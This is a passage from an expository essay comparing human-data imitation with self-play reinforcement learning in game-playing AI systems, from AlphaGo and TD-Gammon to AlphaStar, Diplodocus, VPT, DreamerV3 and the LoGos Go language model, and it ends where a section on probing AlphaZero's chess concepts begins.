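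Accurate prediction does not guarantee good play. Modern Descartes' *Training AlphaGo's Policy Network* gives an example. A professional's next move is usually close to the last one, so a network scores best at prediction by staying close too. Strong players know when to leave a local fight and play elsewhere (tenuki), but a network trained this way does not learn to do so. Suppose that in some position 40% of professionals would play elsewhere, spread evenly over eight places, while 30% would agree on one local reply. The local reply is the most common single move, so a network that always plays the most common move would stay in the fight. Choosing the most common move removes random blunders, but it also creates this fault, which the professionals do not have.

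After self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions, an improved copy of the network won more than 80% of its games against the original, which had learned only from human games. That is a lead of at least 240 Elo points. The improved copy also won 85% of its games against Pachi without any search, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. Dean says the original network won 11% of its games against Pachi, but Silver and colleagues report that figure for an earlier network, also trained only on human games. AlphaGo's original network was probably much stronger. If self-play added about 240 points and the improved copy was 300 points above Pachi, the original was roughly at Pachi's level, which was 2 dan on the amateur scale. Rating differences measured against different opponents don't always add up exactly, but copying human moves evidently gave AlphaGo more of human skill than the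 11% figure suggests.

Human games were a poorer source for the value function. When the team trained a network to predict the winners of KGS games, its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. It had memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. Consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so millions of positions contain far fewer independent examples. When the team instead used one position from each of its 30 million self-play games, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Self-play helped here by supplying more games, which did not need to be better than human ones.

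### Human suggestions and self-taught judgement

To evaluate positions, AlphaGo's search gave equal weight to the value network and to fast simulated games, in which a much simpler policy chose the moves for both sides. That policy predicted only 24.2% of human moves, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network. The combination won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two evaluation methods.

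The search played better when the imitation network suggested moves than when the self-play network did, even though the self-play network beat the imitation network in four out of five games. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas RL concentrates on the single best one. They qualify this explanation with "presumably" and report neither a test of it nor a win rate for the comparison. It is consistent with the disadvantage of a narrow prior described above. The value function, however, worked better when it was derived from the self-play network than from the imitation network.

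Human games do not necessarily make better priors than self-play. AlphaGo's self-play rule did nothing to preserve good alternative moves, but DeepMind trained its later networks on the share of the search each move received, and those shares do preserve them.

This AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none, while evaluating thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had in its match against Garry Kasparov. According to SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, Lee Sedol looked through Fan Hui's games, judged the program to be a top amateur and predicted that he would crush it. Lee confirms in *8 years later* that he expected an easy victory. In the five months before he played it, DeepMind enlarged the program's networks and went through several rounds of training the value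 function on fast games that the full AlphaGo, including search, played against itself. The program Lee faced therefore depended less on human games than the version he had studied.

### Move 37 and move 78

Move 37 of the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone to keep its influence from growing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects first-hand accounts of the reaction. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some people thought the operator had misplaced the stone. Marc Lanctot watched from DeepMind's London office, where Lucas Baker, a colleague who knew both Go and the program, was explaining the moves. Baker was taken aback and had to pause. The people in the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan. Dean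 writes that Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer the move.

The imitation network gave move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000, which delayed the move in the search but could not exclude it. Once the search had tried the move, good ratings would have led to more simulations of it. AlphaGo always plays the move with the most simulations, so by the end the search must have examined move 37 more often than any other. The match version ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, which allowed a long search. AlphaGo adjusted the network's probabilities with a temperature before using them, so the search may not have used exactly 1 in 10,000.

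Silver calls the move a new idea outside human knowledge of the game. Soha's *Từ "Nước đi 37" chấn động toàn cầu* reports that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. This account fits the view that the move was good, but it does not replace the comparison with conventional moves described above.

Lee won the fourth game after a surprising move 78, in which he wedged a white stone between two black ones. AlphaGo then played badly. IT Brew's *where does alphago go now* (2025) recounts that Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing so that the team could look for a fault. They found no bug, and team member Ioannis Antonoglou attributed the loss to the ingenuity of Lee's move. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃* notes that Korean commentators still call it the "divine move".

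According to SMARTmania, AlphaGo's estimate for move 78 was also about 1 in 10,000. If so, the figure cannot mark the limit of human play, because a human played the move. Moves with such low probabilities can also come up regularly. If 100 of the 250 legal moves in a typical position each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a human player will choose one of them on 1% of turns, which is more than once every two games. Most such moves are bad. Moves 37 and 78 stood out because strong players, after some thought, considered them good. Move 78 also shows a drawback of relying on a prior. A plausible explanation for AlphaGo's collapse is that its earlier searches gave Lee's reply too few simulations to reveal how dangerous it was.

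### Starting from random moves

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without human games. It began with random parameters and learned by imitating its own search, in the same training loop that AlphaZero later used. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, running 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had taken months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the conditions of the Seoul match, using 4 TPUs while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

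A second run lasted 40 days, with a network about twice as deep and 29 million games of self-play. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. The ratings below come from a tournament in which each program had five seconds per move.

| Program | Human games in training | Hand-designed inputs and simulated games | Network | Hardware in play | Elo |
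|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | Yes | Yes | Separate policy and value networks | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | Yes | Yes | Separate, larger | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, at the start | Yes | One residual network | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | One residual network | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

In a residual network, each block of layers adds a correction to its input, which makes a deep network easier to train. The final AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055 without search, and search added more than 2,000 points. Without search, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 graphics processors.

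AlphaGo Zero used some human knowledge, so describing it as "without human knowledge" is slightly too strong. The program received the rules and used them to simulate moves and score finished games. Its network had the same grid structure as the board, its training data included rotated and reflected positions because the rules treat these alike, and the engineers tuned the search with the help of a preliminary run. But none of this showed which moves were good before the end of a game. Self-play could still provide results to learn from on the first day. The player who moves second receives 7.5 points of compensation, so a game cannot end in a tie, and even two random players produce a winner.

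### The twin trained on human games

AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero differed in so many ways that the 100–0 result cannot show whether human games had held AlphaGo back. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network with the same architecture as the three-day program's on human games from KGS. They compared how well the two programs played with the same kind of search and 0.4 seconds per move. The program trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up far ahead.

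The twin remained better at predicting human moves. On a separate collection of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught program. It was also the weaker player, as one would expect if some of the play it imitated was wrong. Still, the self-taught program matched nearly half of the professionals' moves without training on any human games. The 40-day program, by far the strongest of the three, matched slightly more than the three-day one, at 51.3%. Its larger network may be part of the reason, but getting stronger clearly did not require moving steadily further from human play.

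Silver and colleagues also write that the twin was better at predicting who won the professional games, but their table shows the opposite. The mean squared error was 0.207 for the twin and 0.177 for the self-taught program (lower is better). If the table is right, the self-taught program was better at predicting the winner even in games between people, and human data gave an advantage only in predicting the next move.

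Because the twins had the same network, the same search and the same thinking time, none of these can explain the gap between them. Several other differences remain:

- The KGS games were amateur games. A twin trained on the same number of professional games might have been stronger.
- The human data were a fixed collection, while self-play kept producing new games, and better ones as the program improved.
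- Self-play used far more computation. At around 150 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, 4.9 million games come to more than a trillion simulations. Training on human games needs none.
- The twin learned from the one move that the human chose, while the self-taught program learned from the share of simulations that the search gave to every move. In the Hex experiments described above, that difference was worth about 50 Elo points.
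- To avoid memorising results, the twin's training gave the value error a weight of only 0.01, against 1 in self-play.

Self-play's fresh games and richer targets are part of what is being tested, so it would make little sense to remove them from the comparison. But another experiment could have replaced the amateur teachers and equalized the computation.

A more important limitation is that the twin was never trained further by self-play. The experiment compares imitation alone with RL alone, and Silver and colleagues' conclusion that RL "achieves much better asymptotic performance" than training on human data holds for that comparison. The original AlphaGo used imitation first and then RL. To find out whether starting from human games had limited AlphaGo's strength, DeepMind would have had to train the twin further with AlphaGo Zero's self-play and see whether it levelled off below the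 program that started from random moves.

AlphaGo Master comes closest to that experiment. It used the same type of network, training algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by learning from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-designed inputs and simulated games. It was rated 1,119 points higher than AlphaGo Lee, which is more than three quarters of the gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. Starting from human games therefore did not prevent a program from far surpassing every human player. The remaining 327 points between Master and Zero might reflect a lasting handicap from human data, but they might equally come from the hand-designed inputs, the simulated games, or differences in network size and training length.

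Another experiment in the same paper suggests that much of the strength came from the network's design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks of different designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual one added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about another 600, partly because evaluation became faster. A combined lead of about 1,200 points means an expected score of 99.9%. A better network could therefore have produced a result close to 100–0 even if the source of the training games had stayed the same, although the gains might have been smaller for a network that learned from human games.

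So human data was unnecessary in Go for reaching or passing the level of the best players. It gave a head start of less than a day, and Silver and colleagues put the extra training time that pure RL needs at "just a few more hours". They also wrote that human data "may" impose a ceiling on performance. Their results show such a ceiling for a system that only imitates, but don't settle whether there is one for a system that imitates first and then learns from its own games. Master, a system of the second kind, has a record that is evidence against a low ceiling.

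### Human patterns found and abandoned

AlphaGo Zero's training games also show the order in which it learned. After three hours it tried greedily to capture stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours its games involved the basics of influence, territory and the survival of groups of stones. A game from hour 70 contained several simultaneous battles and ended in a half-point win.

During training, the program discovered some of the joseki (standard corner sequences) that professionals play. Silver and colleagues chart when five of these first appeared and how often the program played them afterwards. Ten hours into training, its most frequent corner sequence contained a weak move. At 47 hours, the most frequent was the 3-3 invasion, a stone placed inside the opponent's corner, in a form that professionals also use. The program later replaced this with a variation that professionals had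 not known. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Silver says that the program discovered all the joseki that humans played before it began to discard some of them, though the published charts support this claim only for five.

The rediscoveries are good evidence that the human patterns are sound, because three days of self-play produced the same sequences as many generations of human play, and the program could not have copied them. The abandoned patterns are harder to interpret. When a program stops playing a sequence in games against itself, an alternative has scored at least slightly better against its own style of play, but the older sequence may still be nearly as good. Frequencies in self-play don't show whether a joseki was refuted or was only slightly worse.

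AlphaGo Zero learned ladders surprisingly late in its training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn. In a ladder, one player chases a stone with a series of threats, and the escaping player has only one reply to each, so the chain of stones can zigzag across the whole board. The chain is captured if it runs into the edge and escapes if it reaches a friendly stone. Silver and colleagues don't explain the delay. One reason may be that a teacher can state the principle in a sentence and a student can then trace the forced moves with a finger, whereas a search with 1,600 simulations has to follow a line dozens of moves deep before any benefit appears. Human knowledge would have saved the program time here, although it eventually learned ladders without it.

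### Chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, applied the same method to chess and shogi. It again started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in both games, according to Sequoia Capital, which interviewed Antonoglou about the work. Soha reports that it mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, then among the best chess programs. One might have expected AlphaZero to play worse for ignoring centuries of human chess analysis, including decades of analysis done with computers.

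The result makes it unlikely that Go was an exception, but it is weaker evidence about human data than the twin experiment. Stockfish had its own methods of search and evaluation, so its defeat does not show how much difference learning without human games made. Chess and shogi also share the properties that made self-play workable in Go: the two players have directly opposed interests, both see the whole board, and a computer can simulate the consequences of any move exactly.

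## Other games: where human data was needed and where it was not

Go, chess and shogi suit self-play unusually well. Other games have dice, hidden information, thousands of actions before any result, or several players who need one another's help, and in some of them systems that started from random play made almost no progress. Comparing systems that used human data with systems that did not helps explain why. These comparisons are rougher than the one between the twin Go systems because most of the pairs also differ in computing power, network design or the controls available to the system.

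### Backgammon

In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their checkers in opposite directions along a track, and the first to move them all off the end wins. A player can land on an opponent's lone checker and send it back to the start. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) compared two neural-network programs he had written for the game.

Neurogammon, the earlier program, learned from a database of recorded expert games. Its input was the number of checkers at each location, plus hand-crafted features for concepts experts considered important. It played at a strong intermediate level and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad.

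TD-Gammon learned by self-play, using a method called temporal-difference learning. The network estimates the outcome of each position, and training moves each estimate towards the one that follows it. In the simplest version, the change in the network's parameters w after step t is

Δw = α · (vₜ₊₁ − vₜ) · ∇vₜ

where vₜ is the estimate at step t and α is a small constant. If the network gives White a 60% chance of winning and one move later gives 52%, the update lowers its estimate for the earlier position. At the end of the game the actual result replaces vₜ₊₁, so over many games information about who won spreads back from the final positions to the opening. A fuller version, TD(λ), also corrects positions further back, by an amount that shrinks by a factor λ with each step. According to *PureTD* (2026), which describes a new self-play program, Tesauro later found the simple version competitive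 at about half the computation per step.

The first TD-Gammon networks received only the raw board. After 200,000 games, a network with only 40 hidden units (the internal nodes between input and output) played about as well as Neurogammon, which learned from expert games and used expert features. This approach had looked unpromising because the networks began with random play, and two random players can take several thousand moves to finish a game that people finish in 50 or 60.

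Tesauro then gave Neurogammon's features to the self-play network. This made the comparison with Neurogammon closer, because both programs now had the same human concepts and differed mainly in whether their training targets came from experts or self-play. The self-play program was far stronger. The features do not explain all of its improvement over the raw-board network, since version 1.0 was also larger and trained for longer. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, lists it with 80 hidden units and 300,000 training games.

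Against leading human players, TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. These samples are too small to rank the program precisely. If the standard deviation of one game's result is about three points, the average over 40 games has a standard error of nearly half a point per game, which is larger than any version's average loss. Detailed analysis of its moves was more informative. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten best players in the world, examined dozens of its games and concluded that its positional judgement was far better than his, though he still had an edge in some technical endgames. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) later claimed in its abstract that TD-Gammon with a shallow search surpassed even the best human players.

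The program also changed opening advice. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had used the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 to "slot", which means moving a single checker to a valuable point and accepting a high risk that the opponent hits it. TD-Gammon rated it better to "split" the two rearmost checkers. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout, in which TD-Gammon played both options to the end many times with different dice, and splitting had the better average result. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

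This is close to the test proposed above for AlphaGo's move 37. But TD-Gammon itself evaluated the moves, so a systematic error in its play could have favoured its own choice. Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is larger than the difference between many good moves. However, the positions a player chooses between are much alike, so the network's errors on them are similar and largely cancel. The tournament results give some independent support, though wins depend on much more than one opening choice. A program trained to copy the experts of that period would have learned to slot, because nearly all of them favoured it.

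Rollouts also turned up less obvious cases. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a natural play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon would instead have advanced two of his rear checkers to a point that players considered inferior for defence. In its rollout, that play scored nearly a tenth of a point better.

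Tesauro attributes part of TD-Gammon's success to the dice. Random rolls lead self-play into positions that neither side would have chosen, much as AlphaZero's added noise does. They also help ensure that even a game between random players ends, so the network always gets a result. Pollack and Blair's *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* supports the view that backgammon itself suits learning through self-play. They started with a network whose weights were all zero and made it competitive with simple hill-climbing, which tries small changes and keeps those that win. They did not use temporal-difference learning or any other RL. TD-Gammon's success is therefore strong evidence that backgammon did not require expert games, but weaker evidence about games where a program learns less from random play.

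### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight in real time, each seeing only what is near their own units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the game. AlphaStar chooses from about 10^26 possible actions at each step and receives the result of the game only after taking thousands of actions.

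AlphaStar first learned to predict people's actions from recorded games. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which proposes a benchmark for learning from such recordings, counts about 20 million publicly available games. The imitation policy reached an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, the official online service, higher than 84% of human players. After 44 days of RL, AlphaStar's final ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 for the game's three "races", which have different units and buildings. These ratings were above those of 99.8% of ranked players.

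DeepMind kept using the human data after RL began. Training penalized AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. In part of its training, AlphaStar also received a reward for following a strategy sampled from human games, such as the order in which a player built buildings. Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses of the human data separately in a smaller experiment, with one map, one race and a limit of 10^10 steps of RL.

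| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, plus strategies sampled from human games | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent has 418. The agent trained without human data was rated 269 points below that opponent, which gives it an expected score of about 18% against it. Starting RL from human play added only 84 points to imitation alone. Keeping the agent close to human play during RL, and giving it human strategies to practise, added another 520. AlphaStar therefore needed human games most during RL, the stage when the two-step story has the system leave human play behind.

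Vinyals and colleagues use aircraft to explain why random exploration fails. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. To benefit from air units, it must build them through a precise series of actions and then control them skilfully. If it builds aircraft but uses them badly, it will lose more often than before, so it will learn through RL to stop building them. In StarCraft, unlike in Go, an agent can't find a good new strategy by trying one odd move, and the first steps towards one usually make it play worse. Human games provide the whole series of steps, and the penalty stops the agent from abandoning a strategy before it has learned to use it.

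The choice of opponents also mattered. AlphaStar's training "league" included agents meant to find weaknesses in the main ones. Training against a mixture of current and past opponents gave the main agent a rating of 1,540, and adding the weakness-finding agents raised it to 1,824. Self-play against only the latest version gave a rating of 1,519, but the agent lost more of its ability to beat its earlier versions. Removing human data had a much larger effect than any of these changes, lowering the rating by 1,391 points.

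This comparison is unusually well controlled because the RL agents had the same limit on training steps, but it does not prove that StarCraft cannot be learned from scratch. The limit of 10^10 steps may have been too low, since a learner may make no visible progress for a long time and then improve quickly. *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (Risi and Preuss, 2020) concludes that self-play is "seemingly not" the solution for all games, but suggests that the obstacle may be the number of actions and states.

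AlphaStar is good evidence for capture but only moderate evidence for extension. The final agent was far stronger than its imitation policy, but *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) notes that the last part of the imitation training used games by players rated above 6,200. Two of the three final ratings are below that figure and the third is barely above it, so AlphaStar had roughly caught up with the best players it imitated. Its style still surprised professionals. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) quotes one of them, Diego Schwimer, who called its play "unimaginably unusual" and wondered how much of the game professionals had explored. Another, Grzegorz Komincz, could still spot some of its weaknesses.

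### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players write secret orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time. Attacks usually succeed only with support from other units, often another player's, so players need allies, but their promises are not binding. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves.

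In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook trained agents for this version without human data. A player may have more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders per turn, so their method kept a manageable set of candidate orders and searched for better ones to add. The agent was superhuman in a popular two-player variant. They then trained an agent from scratch for the full seven-player game. It played well among copies of itself but poorly when surrounded by agents trained from human games, whose strategies were incompatible with its own.

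Comparing the two versions is informative because the method and the type of orders were the same in both. The two-player game is zero-sum, so the guarantee described above applies to it, while the seven-player game raises the problem of equilibrium selection. The evidence for this comes mainly from play against opponents that imitate people, which are an imperfect substitute for human players.

One remedy is to keep the search close to human behaviour. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL. It begins with an imitation policy τ, which estimates how likely a person is to choose each action a. It then assumes that each player maximises expected value minus λ times the KL divergence from τ. For given policies of the other players, the best choice is

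π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the expected value of action a against those policies. This is the formula used above for language models, with human play in place of the base model. Because every player's best choice depends on everyone else's, the search updates all the policies repeatedly.

The parameter λ determines how closely the agent follows human habits. With a very large λ, the agent imitates people, and as λ approaches zero, their habits stop affecting its choices. Suppose people choose one action 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the rarer action is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the agent is still more than four times as likely to choose the common action. With λ = 0.01, it is about 1,800 times as likely to choose the rarer one.

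Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined a version of piKL with self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their search lets λ differ between players, so the agent can use a small λ to pursue value while assuming that others stay closer to human habits. The networks then learn from the search, as in expert iteration, and the penalty for departing from human play keeps this loop from drifting to conventions that only copies of the agent follow.

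Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games. On an Elo-type rating they ranked first and third, with a human second. The participants ranged from beginners to experts, so the average scores partly reflect games against weak players. Diplodocus could compete with the best people in the tournament while playing among humans, which the agent trained from scratch had not been shown to do. It is less clear whether Diplodocus was better than the best human players in general.

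### Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, players explore a world of blocks, collect materials and make tools. Getting a diamond takes a long sequence of steps. The player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, and a furnace to turn the ore into iron. The player can then make an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds, but has to find one underground. A system acting at random would almost never earn a reward given only for getting the diamond.

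In *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI used online videos of people playing Minecraft to train a policy called VPT. The videos did not record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used these records to train a network to infer each action from the images before and after it, then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online video. Finally, they trained VPT to imitate the labelled actions.

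RL came next, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. VPT eventually made the pickaxe, which takes experienced players more than 20 minutes, in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. An agent that began RL with random parameters obtained almost no reward. An agent that began from imitation made much less progress without a penalty for departing from it than with one, apparently because it forgot skills it would need later. AlphaStar had shown the same pattern.

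DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human examples, although it had seemed reasonable to conclude that the game required human data. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues first described it in 2023 and later in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025). DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of the system's actions, and trains its policy mostly on sequences that this network generates. It can therefore learn more from each rare success than a method that uses each experience only once. It reliably found diamonds within 100 million steps of experience.

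The two systems faced slightly different tasks. VPT controlled the game with a mouse and keyboard and moved items around in menus as a person would. DreamerV3 chose from a short list of actions, some of which made a tool directly. Its designers also shortened the time needed to break a block, because an exploring policy rarely keeps pressing one button for hundreds of steps. But VPT's goal was harder, because a diamond pickaxe requires three diamonds. Learning without human data used less computing power here, whereas in Go it used more. VPT's imitation training ran on 720 graphics processors for nine days, while DreamerV3 trained on a single processor.

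Both systems received rewards for intermediate items, so they could start learning before they found a diamond. DreamerV3 got a point for each of 12 milestones. From this list it could learn which steps matter, which VPT could also have learned from the videos. DreamerV3 therefore shows that a system can learn Minecraft without demonstrations, given such a list and simpler controls. It does not show how either system would do if rewarded only for finding a diamond.

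### Poker, Dota 2 and Stratego

Several other programs reached expert level or beyond without learning from human games. In poker, players cannot see one another's cards, so a good player has to bluff and be unpredictable. Libratus, by Brown and Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals in 2017. It won by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Their later program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, winning about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands.

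Pluribus, which plays six-player poker, is an exception to the lesson from Diplomacy. Self-play is not guaranteed to give good results with six players, but it produced a strategy that worked against people. This is probably because the rules of poker forbid players to work together, so there are few alliances or conventions for a program to misread. The number of players seems to matter less than how much each player depends on the others' cooperation.

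Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, which had trained by self-play for ten months without human games to copy, beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. Its designers limited the game to 17 of more than 100 characters. A match takes about 20,000 steps, with thousands of possible actions at each, so rewards given only for winning would have been rare. OpenAI's engineers drew on human knowledge of the game to add rewards for events that players regard as progress, such as earning gold, killing opponents and destroying buildings. They also wrote fixed rules for some decisions, including which items to buy.

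In their survey of self-play, Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI Five and AlphaStar as video-game systems whose strategies surpassed human expertise. OpenAI Five relied on hand-made rewards, while AlphaStar relied on recorded human games. No experiment has compared these approaches in the same game with the same computing power, so it is unclear whether StarCraft needed demonstrations or whether good enough intermediate rewards would have worked instead.

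In Stratego, each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, and a game can take hundreds of moves. DeepMind's DeepNash, which learned by self-play without human games or search, won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert players online in 2022. That result left open whether self-play could surpass the best humans. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a program that surpassed them by a wide margin after training that cost only a few thousand dollars. Unlike DeepNash, the program searches during play. As in Minecraft, a better method achieved what an earlier method without human data had not.

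### A language model that learned Go

General language models contain a lot of knowledge about Go but play it badly. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the two steps to two versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The result, LoGos, takes a game as a list of moves, writes out its reasoning, and then gives its next move and its estimated chance of winning.

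The team drew 10 million positions from games by professionals and top amateurs, but trained the model on analysis by KataGo, a Go engine that uses tree search, rather than on the players' moves. For each position, they put KataGo's preferred moves, likely continuations and winning chances into a written template. They mixed these texts with 100,000 human comments on positions and with worked solutions in mathematics and programming. They then used RL, giving the model higher rewards for moves that KataGo ranked higher and for accurate estimates of the winning chance.

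Ma and colleagues measured strength on 1,000 test positions, counting a move as correct if it was among KataGo's candidates. Before RL, the models scored between 60% and 70%, close to the 67.4% scored by a network trained to imitate human beginners. After RL, the larger model scored 88.6%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained to imitate 9-dan players (professionals and the strongest amateurs). The best general language model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 34.3%.

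The improvement from beginner level is large, but LoGos surpassed the 9-dan imitator by only eight positions out of 1,000. Ma and colleagues report no error bars, but a score near 88% on a test of this size has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the two may be equal. The test also narrows differences in skill, since a beginner already finds an acceptable move two times out of three, while a single blunder can lose a full game. In one game they analyse, LoGos led a strong Go program for 160 moves, then made several mistakes within 40 moves and lost. Its accuracy declined as the list of moves grew longer, although adding a numerical representation of the board largely solved this.

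Ma and colleagues defend the test by showing that its scores have a 0.92 correlation with Elo ratings from games between several models. Such a correlation can come mostly from the wide gap between weak and strong models, and it is little help in comparing two that are eight positions apart. The researchers also played LoGos against other programs, which is better evidence of its general strength. But the imitation network is only a model of 9-dan players, so matching it does not show that LoGos could beat those players in a match.

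KataGo supplied both the examples and the reward, so LoGos was learning from a Go engine and did not need to discover anything KataGo lacked. The test could not have detected such a discovery either, because a good move outside KataGo's list would count as wrong. The study shows a language model overtaking an imitation of strong humans by one measure, with help from a stronger machine, which is not extension in the sense used here.

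It is better evidence about what RL needs at the start. When Ma and colleagues applied the same RL to models that had general reasoning skill but no Go training, accuracy improved but never reached that of the beginner imitator. Another version, trained to name KataGo's preferred move without the written analysis, stayed below 50% accuracy after RL. These results fit the theory that RL works only if the starting model already produces good attempts often enough to reward them.

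LoGos's explanations were less reliable than its moves. Top amateurs who reviewed 226 responses judged 218 of the moves correct, but only 125 of the explanations. The reward had covered moves and winning chances but not explanations.

### When human data makes the difference

In these games, human data mattered most when a learner starting from random behaviour would almost never receive a useful reward, as with AlphaStar and VPT. When designers did not use demonstrations, they often made rewards more frequent, as OpenAI did for Dota 2 and Hafner and colleagues did for Minecraft. Learning "without human data" can therefore still involve much human knowledge, in the rewards, the controls or, for TD-Gammon, the board features given to the network.

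A huge number of possible actions makes random success rarer, but two-player Diplomacy shows that it does not always make human data necessary. The need for human data depends more on whether small changes in behaviour lead to small improvements that the learner can detect. Human conventions are a separate problem. The seven-player Diplomacy agent had enough reward to learn to play well among its copies, but it lacked knowledge of how people play.

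Whether human data is needed also depends on the method and the amount of computing power. The results in Minecraft and Stratego changed within three years as methods improved. Few of these pairs use equal computing power, and the advantage is not always on the same side. Most of them can therefore show that a game is learnable without human data, but not how much the data helps. The StarCraft experiment comes closest to measuring that.

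AlphaStar, Diplodocus and VPT all used human behaviour to restrain RL as well as to start it. None clearly surpassed the best people, whereas the strongest programs in backgammon, two-player poker and Stratego did. The restraint may have limited them, since a penalty for departing from human behaviour also discourages good strategies that people rarely use. But designers chose it for games in which learning was already difficult, and that difficulty alone could explain the weaker results. Separating the two explanations would require relaxing the penalty late in training, once the agent can play well, and seeing whether its play improves or gets much worse.

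## What trained systems discovered and what they missed

Researchers have to examine what a program's network computes to tell whether it wins with familiar ideas or new ones, and they have to find positions it plays badly to learn what it lacks. AlphaZero suits this work because it never saw a human game, so any ideas its network shares with people must come from the game itself.

### Human concepts in a self-taught network

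McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if a player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Another, "mobility", scores how freely a player's pieces can move. They took many concepts from the formulas that the chess engine Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate positions, and wrote another 116.

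They then ran positions from human games through the network. Each of its 20 blocks produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, for every position. For each concept and each block, the researchers fitted a linear probe:

g(z) = w · z + b

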